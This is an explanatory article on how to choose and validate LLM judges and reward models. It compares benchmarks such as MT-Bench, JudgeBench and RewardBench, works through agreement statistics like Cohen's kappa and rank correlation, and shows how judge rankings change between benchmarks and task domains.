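# Choosing an LLM judge: why one benchmark is not enough, and how to test a judge on several dimensions

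## What an LLM judge is and how one is usually chosen

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to assess the output of other models. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a score, a preference or a label. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, filter training data, supply the reward when training a new model, and stop harmful replies before they reach a user.

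LLM judges became common because human grading is slow and expensive and older automatic metrics are crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *From Generation to Judgment* that such metrics do poorly on open-ended answers. But judges also make mistakes, so a team needs a reason to choose one model over another. Teams usually rely on a model's rank in a published table, and how useful that rank is depends on what the judge had to do in the test.

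### Scores, choices and safety labels

The simplest request is to show the judge one question and one answer and ask for a score. A typical prompt, from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), has the judge consider the answer's helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and so on, write a short explanation, and then give a score from 1 to 10. The score combines several qualities, but the prompt doesn't specify how much each one counts. Whole-number scores are also coarse. For a finer scale, *Poolwise* (2026) averages the rating digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, or averages ten sampled ratings for closed models.

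A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that direct comparison can catch small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. The cautious remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them, the prompt can include a reference solution. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, including one cut GPT-4's grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

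Safety judges return a label. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model, trained at Meta, that reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated. The model classifies prompts and replies as separate tasks because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

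Later safety judges vary this design. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or audience. Comparing such a judge with a two-label test set requires first deciding whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a written policy supplied by the developer and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, though OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

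### Reward models and prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions. A reward model is a judge that developers have trained to return a number directly. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single value, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person (or another model) has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores r of two answers A and B into the probability that A is the preferred one:

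P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore means little without the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

A user can quickly change a prompted judge's standard by rewriting its instructions, whereas a reward model's standard comes from its training data. Some reward models offer a little more choice by scoring attributes such as helpfulness separately. A reward model normally gives no explanation, but it scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. The two kinds overlap, since developers also train models to write out comparisons and use prompted judges to supply rewards.

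### How a judge benchmark is built

Each item in a judge benchmark has a prompt, two or more responses and a reference label that records which response should win. The tester runs the judge on every item and calculates the share of verdicts that match the label. This share is the exact-match agreement, listed as accuracy in many tables. The label may be a preference label, based on which response a person liked better, or a correctness label, based on which response is right according to a known answer, a program or an expert.

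Four benchmarks recur in research on LLM judges. MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023) has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Its labels are the preferences of 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six chatbots.

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A judge gets an item right when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing would get about half right. The original leaderboard averaged the section scores into one number, which also included older preference data at half weight.

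Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. They took hard questions with checkable answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Since the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which one is correct.

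*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five domains, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25%. The final score is a plain average of the six domain scores.

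For example, the conference version of *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) prints a test question about the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The correct answer is 0.5 bits. One response derives 0.5, and the other derives 0.7925 just as fluently. A reader who doesn't know the subject has almost no way to tell which is right.

A judge's benchmark score depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as on the model and the items. Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Reward models lose nothing under this rule. Tan and colleagues report 62.3% for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 40.9% for the same base model with a prompt, but some of that gap may reflect the prompted model's sensitivity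 to order rather than a weaker ability to spot errors. GPT-4o scored 56.6% in their test but 66.7% on the same benchmark in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which used its own prompt and took one verdict per pair.

### Taking the top of the table

People usually choose a judge by taking a model at or near the top of a leaderboard. Researchers do the same when they need strong judges to study. Tan and colleagues took their reward models from the leading entries on RewardBench. *reWordBench* (2025) started with the ten reward models of one type that ranked highest on RewardBench on 2 December 2024, and kept seven after removing superseded versions.

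Some teams test candidate judges on their own benchmark. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, had three legal experts grade the responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each legal domain. It then compared three candidate judges and adopted the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'. This is better evidence than a public leaderboard because the judges are tested on the kind of answer the chosen one will later grade. But the choice still rests on one number, and correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous overall. A judge that gave every answer two marks too many would correlate perfectly with the experts, yet it would inflate the benchmark's main result, the share of available marks that a model earns.

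The rule has some merit because it takes almost no effort to follow, and the labels behind a good leaderboard can be accurate. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check of 50 RewardBench items, chosen from those the ten best models most often got wrong, where bad labels should be easiest to find. The majority vote of three annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 98% of the time.

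An average score can hide large differences between judges. In the 2024 table of Lambert and colleagues, Tulu 2 DPO 70B and Llama 3 70B Instruct have similar totals, 76.1 and 75.4, but they score 83.9 and 69.2 on the safety section. Someone choosing a safety judge by the total would have missed that gap of almost 15 points. Malik and colleagues also warn against simply taking the top model from their table to use in training another model.

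### What an agreement rate is worth

Much of the early confidence in agreement rates comes from a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human voters on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the voters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. This was good evidence at the time that a model could stand in for a human voter, but GPT-4 and the chatbots it judged are now long out of date. The agreement rate also depended on which chatbots were compared. The six ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and agreement was about 70% when two were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Two versions of one product are likely to be close in quality, so a team comparing them should expect agreement nearer the low end.

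Raw agreement also includes lucky hits. Cohen's kappa removes what chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

In this formula, p_o is how often the judge's labels actually match the reference labels, and p_e is how often they would match by luck alone. To calculate p_e, we multiply the judge's share of each label by the reference's share of the same label and add up the products. If there are two labels and both the judge and the reference use each one half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 85% then gives (0.85 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.70, so the judge's agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

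Correcting for chance agreement matters more when the labels are uneven. If 90% of the messages in a safety test are harmless, a judge that always answers "safe" has 90% agreement but a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues describe a similar problem in RewardBench, whose standard loader for prompted judges puts every chosen response first. The reference label is then always "A", so kappa is 0 for every judge, however good, unless the tester shuffles the order.

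Norman and colleagues compare 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, exact match ranges from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranges from only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance does not produce a gap this wide, although they present it as the effect of chance. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% exact match would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their exact-match figure excludes and their kappa seems to include. On RewardBench, which has two labels in random order, the formula gives roughly the kappa they report. GPT-4o's exact match of 88.3% implies a kappa of 0.77, and they report 0.745.

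Sampling error is the other thing to allow for. An agreement rate p measured on n independent items has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)

and the true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95% of cases. At 85% agreement the standard error is 1.9 percentage points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 0.7 points on the 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that Norman and colleagues used. For JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs alone it is 5.5 points. The MT-Bench figure is too optimistic, since all those comparisons come from only 80 questions and are not independent.

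These margins are often too wide to separate the judges at the top of a table. In the MT-Bench exact-match column, the top seven of the 21 judges are within one point of each other. A paired comparison, which looks only at the items on which two judges differ, can detect smaller differences than two separate standard errors can, but a leaderboard that lists only scores does not provide one. The 2023 result is also uncertain. Its 85% is based on 859 votes and its 81% on 479, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It is fair to conclude that the judge agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other, but not safe to conclude that it agreed more often.

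### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer when shown the same item again, and valid if its answers measure what the user means to measure. A judge must be reliable to be fully valid, because two contradictory verdicts on the same item cannot both be right, but a reliable judge can still be entirely invalid.

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, is the clearest case in Norman and colleagues' data of a judge that is consistent but biased. Its test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992 out of a possible 1, the highest they measured. Yet when they showed every pair of answers in both orders, so that each position should have won half the time, one position won about 69% of the time. They ran all judges at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so a high repeat score is easy to get. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that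 adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swapped orders from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt, partly because greater consistency need not mean greater accuracy.

A judge's validity depends on its purpose, so no single figure can measure it. Agreement with MT-Bench's voters is evidence about what people like, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure and largely neglects safety. In the earlier channel-capacity question, a voter who could not check the derivation might well prefer the answer of 0.7925 bits because it reads better. A judge with the same preference would gain a point on a preference benchmark and lose one on JudgeBench. Over many such items, the two benchmarks can rank the same judges differently.

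## How judge rankings change from one benchmark to another

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, using the same comparison prompt throughout. Some judges ranked very differently from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench.

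### Twenty-one judges, three benchmarks

The judges came from nine providers, and all were prompted general-purpose models, not trained reward models. The oldest, Mixtral 8x22B, dates from April 2024 and the newest from March 2026. Each judge gave one verdict on every item, and Norman and colleagues ranked the judges on each benchmark by kappa. Further runs, in which judges saw items again or in the opposite order, brought the total to about 541,000 judgments.

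Many recent models reason at length before they answer. Norman's team turned off or capped this reasoning in most of those models, to keep the judges comparable and to stop the reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. The rankings therefore apply to judges that answer with little or no reasoning, and the order may be different for judges that are allowed to reason at length.

The table gives the ranks of nine of the 21 judges and the most places that each one moves between any two benchmarks.

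| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 16 | 15 | 6 |

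Eleven of the 21 judges move at least four places between one benchmark and another. Llama falls the furthest, by 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks in the top three on all three benchmarks. The paper's text also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as doing so, but the full table of ranks puts it fourth on RewardBench, with a kappa 0.001 below GPT-oss 120B's.

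Norman and colleagues do not report how well the three orders match overall, but their ranks are enough to calculate it. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for two identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and -1 for exactly opposite ones. If d is the difference between a judge's two ranks and n is the number of judges, then

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1))

For MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the squared differences in rank add up to 766, of which Llama alone contributes 225. That gives a Spearman correlation of 1 - 4,596/9,240, or about 0.50. The correlation is 0.51 for MT-Bench and RewardBench, but 0.89 for JudgeBench and RewardBench. MT-Bench is the outlier, and it is the only one of the three whose labels are all human preferences. These figures are rough because there are only 21 judges, and a 95% interval around the 0.50 would run from about 0.1 to 0.8.

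Much of the 0.89 rank correlation between RewardBench and JudgeBench comes from the wide range of judges. Small or old models such as Qwen 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini are near the bottom of both lists, and recent large models are near the top. Among the ten best judges on JudgeBench, the rank correlation with RewardBench is only about 0.26. Ten judges are too few for a firm estimate, but a team would normally be choosing among judges like these, so it could lose more by using RewardBench in place of JudgeBench than the 0.89 would imply.

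### Why the preference test gives a different order

Because the benchmarks' labels record different things, a judge could be good at predicting what MT-Bench's voters liked but poor at finding JudgeBench's correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 fit that description, since both place in the top five on MT-Bench but much lower on the other two benchmarks.

The scores on MT-Bench are also much closer together. The gap in kappa between the best and worst judges is 0.135 on MT-Bench, 0.281 on RewardBench and 0.604 on JudgeBench. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 over nearly two years, and their kappa on JudgeBench rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. On MT-Bench, it barely changes, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

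Part of the reason is that human voters disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. Suppose each voter picks the majority's choice with the same probability p. Two voters then agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². Zheng and colleagues measured 81% agreement between voters, which implies that p is about 0.89. Even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore match only about 89% of individual votes. GPT-4 reached 85% in 2023, and the best exact match among the 21 judges of 2026 is 85.1%. The two studies differ in procedure, but a judge already at 85% had little room to improve.

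When scores are this close together, a tiny difference can move a judge many places. Llama 3.3 70B and Minimax M2.7 are nearly level on MT-Bench, with exact matches of 84.1% and 82.8%, but Minimax is far ahead on JudgeBench, with 86.8% to Llama's 66.4%. It would therefore be misleading to say only that each model wins one test.

Sampling error can also reorder the top seven judges on MT-Bench, but it probably doesn't fully explain the changes in ranking. Across all 21 judges, the MT-Bench rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about twice the standard error of a single rate. If MT-Bench and JudgeBench measured the same ability, their rates would still have a correlation of roughly 0.8 despite this noise. That estimate is too high because the comparisons are not independent.

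Some of the changes in rank may also reflect which models were allowed to reason before answering. The paper's configuration table lists no restriction on reasoning for GPT-oss 120B or Minimax M2.7, and both climb on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work through a hard problem. DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning switched off, falls ten places. The evidence is mixed, because the paper's limitations section names Minimax among the models whose reasoning the team suppressed, and Kimi K2.5 came fourth on JudgeBench with its reasoning disabled.

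### How ties affect kappa

On MT-Bench, exact match exceeds kappa by 38.6 points on average, against 10.4 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise the agreement expected by chance. However, chance agreement rises when labels are uneven. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, has an extreme case of uneven labels. Two reviewers checked 200 actions by agents and agreed on 95.5% of them, yet kappa was only 0.173. One reviewer marked 197 of the actions correct and the other 192, so chance alone would produce agreement on 94.6%.

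Ties are a more likely cause of the gap, because exact match leaves out items that voters called ties and kappa seems to include them. For example, suppose that a fifth of the human labels are ties, the rest are split evenly between A and B, and the judge picks A and B equally often but never declares a tie. If the judge is right on 85% of the items without ties, it agrees with the voters on 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of all items. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 40%, so kappa is (0.68 - 0.40) / (1 - 0.40) = 0.47, within the reported range of 0.376 to 0.511. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 agreed with voters 66% of the time when ties counted, which gives a similar kappa of 0.49 if the three labels are equally common.

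So ties probably account for most of the unexplained gap. Norman and colleagues plan to release the verdicts on individual items, which would show whether this is right.

This also affects the ranking, because a judge's kappa on MT-Bench then depends partly on how readily it declares a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 is thirteenth on MT-Bench by kappa but sixth by exact match. If we rank all the judges by exact match on every benchmark, the correlation of MT-Bench with JudgeBench rises from 0.50 to about 0.63, and with RewardBench from 0.51 to about 0.73. JudgeBench and RewardBench still correlate more strongly with each other, at about 0.88.

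Even on JudgeBench, which has no ties in its labels, the top-ranked judge depends on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match, 96.4% to 95.6%, but trails it on kappa, 0.841 to 0.875. The lead in exact match is about three of the 350 pairs. With two balanced labels, an exact match of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, so the two measures are probably not calculated from the same verdicts here either.

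### What an average hides

Rankings also disagree within a single benchmark. RewardBench 2 averages scores from six domains, and Malik and colleagues publish the score for each domain. The table shows the percentage scores of five judges near the top of their list.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
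| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Several good answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

Among the 21 leading judges that Malik's team list, the overall leader is a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. It comes first in two of the six domains, precise instructions and staying on topic, and a different judge leads each of the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth overall but has the best maths score, 12 points above the overall leader's. With 183 maths prompts, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The leader's 4.4-point advantage over Gemini on precise instructions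 is much weaker evidence of a real difference, because with 160 prompts the standard error is over 5 points.

The average gives each domain a sixth of the weight, whatever its size or importance to the user. The 102 questions with several good answers count as much in total as the 495 on staying on topic. For a team that cares only about factuality and maths, and equally about both, Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat the overall leader by 82.7 to 81.1.

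The domains also differ in where their labels come from. For precise instructions, a program checks whether a response obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". For factuality, Malik and colleagues had two language models label each response and kept the label only when both agreed, with spot checks by people. A judge's factuality score may therefore partly measure how much the judge resembles those two models.

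### Two tests of the same skill

Even a score for the right domain may not carry over to another test of the same skill. The Skywork model had the best score for precise instructions in Malik's list, at 66.3%. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and 21 other judges on a harder version of the task, judging whether responses follow instructions.

The benchmark has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some constraints come from earlier turns of a conversation or from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For each instruction, one model wrote eight responses, and human annotators or scripts checked every response against every constraint. One response counts as better than another only if it meets all the constraints that the other meets and at least one more. The judge ranks the responses, and its score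 is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the ranking agrees perfectly with these comparisons and 0 if it is unrelated to them.

The Skywork model had a tau of 0.133, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, had a tau of 0.513. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so these scores correspond to about 57% and 76% of pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 50%. Other strong entries on RewardBench 2 did no better than Skywork. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.081, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained by Malik's team scored 0.124.

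Judges do rather different work on the two benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, a judge picks the one response out of four that satisfies a single added rule, which a program can check. In IF-RewardBench, a judge applies many rules at once, some of them about style or suitability for a social situation. The Skywork model did worst when there was a system prompt, with a tau of 0.039. The models' age may also explain part of the gap, since Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the Gemini models in Malik's list.

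Reward models are not always worse than prompted ones. The Skywork model beat Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.054, and remained the best of the dedicated reward models. Scores also depended on how the judge was asked to evaluate responses. The open model GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 when it verified a checklist of constraints one by one, against 0.270 when it compared whole responses. Without its reasoning, the checklist score fell to 0.284. That drop makes it more plausible that the limits on reasoning affected the ranks in Norman's study.

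Two versions of the same reward model can also rank in a different order on different benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork version built on Llama 3.1 leads the version built on Qwen3 8B by 84.1% to 78.4%. The order reverses on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests whether judges adapt to what a particular user wants. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt that only one of them suits. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. The Qwen version picked the right response 49.2% of the time and the Llama version 46.6%, where guessing would get 25%. The difference is small, but the Qwen version was ahead in all four subject areas. Someone choosing between the two to judge responses for varied audiences could not rely on the Llama version's six-point lead on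 RewardBench 2.

### A wider range of tasks

Benchmarks for judges concentrate on chat, reasoning and safety, but teams use judges for many other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets, including translation, summaries, dialogue, grammar and toxicity. Agreement was measured with kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

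On average, GPT-4o did best on the graded datasets, with a correlation of 0.50, and tied with Llama 3.1 70B on the labelled ones, with a kappa of 0.28. But Mixtral 8x22B did better than GPT-4o on some tasks, with a kappa of 0.54 against 0.34 on whether sentences are acceptable English, and a correlation of 0.54 against 0.35 on the quality of summaries. On one safety dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was -0.24, worse than chance, although individual human raters also agreed poorly with the combined human view (about 0.27).

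These models are all out of date now, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. The variation from task to task is more likely to still apply, because Norman found similar variation with models from 2026. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, on graded tasks, every model agreed more with non-expert annotators than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily, but they call this speculative. If they are right, a judge would look better when validated against crowd votes than against specialists.

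### Using the strongest general model

Someone could argue that these changes in ranking don't matter much in practice, because a team can skip the judge leaderboards and use the most capable general model it can afford.

There is decent evidence that a strong recent model is a sensible default judge for a team that can't run its own tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rank in the top four on all three of Norman's benchmarks. In the test by Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of any judge, with 0.609 when given a checklist, though people scored 0.755. But a model that is strong in general may still judge some tasks poorly, and the clearest example involves models newer than any in Norman's study.

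*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

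The 19 models in the test scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would get 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the steadiest judges in Norman's study, also scored within the guessing range, as did the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

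The benchmark is too small to rank these models. Each score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from guessing. The labels are also questionable. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, and Baig and colleagues traced 17% of later disagreements to someone misreading a proposal. The results do support the narrower claim that strong performance elsewhere was not enough for this task.

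The models failed partly because they applied the wrong standard. Each proposal answers a question about safety research, and the rubric told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it answers that question. The models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, so changing that setting alone could move it from near chance to first place.

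*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives models a different task with research proposals. It pairs experiments from published machine-learning papers with copies in which a small change introduces a flaw in the method. To succeed on a pair, a model must pick the sound version in both presentation orders, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time. Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Some of its misses may be due to invalid items, since a human check suggested that only about 86% of the items are valid. The result is good evidence for using Opus 5 to catch faulty experiments, but not for using it to decide which experiments are worth running.

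## Testing whether a judge recognises correct answers

A preference label can reflect correctness only as far as the person who gives it can check the answer. Tan and colleagues argue that when a problem is too hard for people to check, as in the channel-capacity example, they tend to pick the response that seems more plausible or is longer.

Tan's results also show that judges with similar MT-Bench scores can differ on JudgeBench. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within half a point of each other on MT-Bench but scored 52.3%, 56.6% and 64.3% on JudgeBench.

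### Hard questions with known answers

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench around three criteria, in order of priority. A judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only when the responses are equal on both. Their example is a question about the capital of Spain. "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but is an attempt to answer it. "Barcelona" should lose to any correct answer, whatever its style.

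Putting instruction-following ahead of correctness is sensible in most cases, but not all. Applied strictly, this order would rank a wrong answer of the requested length above a right answer that runs one sentence over, and few users would agree with that. A team has to decide which broken instructions matter more than a factual error. JudgeBench mostly avoids this problem because its pairs differ in correctness.

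Each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o gave to the same question. The idea is that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The questions come from college-level exams (154 pairs), reasoning puzzles (98), maths competitions (56) and programming contests (42), all of which have answer keys or test programs. Answer-checking programs sometimes reject a correct answer because of its formatting, and a judge could then be marked correct just for spotting the odd format. Tan's team therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too, and dropped any response where its verdict differed from the program's.

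This method makes the test unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. GPT-4o's score on the standard set therefore slightly understates how well it judges.

JudgeBench is also no longer very hard. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 84.9% when it had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, and the best of the 21 judges compared in 2026 exceeded 95% on single verdicts. JudgeBench can still identify a weak judge, but a team choosing between strong ones needs harder questions.

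### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Tan and colleagues checked their idea by asking four models to solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answers. For three of the four, the overall scores for solving and judging were within about two points. The match was poorer within subjects. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but judged only 60% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas in maths it solved 59% of problems and judged 75% of pairs correctly. Similar averages also don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

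In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested that link question by question. They used 160 questions from BFF-Bench, which financial professionals wrote with full reference answers, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Human experts gave three verdicts on each response, and a single error made a response incorrect. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the team could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

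The table shows the agreement, measured by kappa, between each of three judges and the experts on which response in a pair was correct. Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with one written by a human.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
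| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | -0.08 | -0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions that it couldn't answer. A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed from 0.30 to 0.83, close to its level on the rest, so its low kappa came mainly from lacking the answer, not from those questions being harder to grade. The effect was as large when judges graded one response at a time, with GPT-4o's kappa on its failed questions rising from 0.16 to 0.81.

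Some judging prompts tell the model to write its own solution before comparing. These results suggest that doing so helps when the solution is right and may do harm when it is wrong. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answers as references, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap.

The reference must be correct, but a person does not have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that the team had deliberately made wrong. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one. The check is essential, because Krumdick's team found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40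 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions.

Even with a good reference answer, the judge has to compare it with a response that may use different words or notation. VerifyBench tests this. According to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, GPT-5 scored 96.1% on the standard version and 90.5% on the hard one, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.3% to 54.7%.

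The judges in *No Free Labels* are now old, and current models could answer many of the questions those judges could not. The gap will probably remain for questions that current models cannot answer, and teams that use judges on research-level or specialist work will encounter many of them.

### Answers based on documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they retrieve documents and answer from them. A good answer must be faithful, meaning that the documents support its claims. If the documents don't contain the answer, the system should report that. A judge that is good at maths can still be bad at checking these two requirements.

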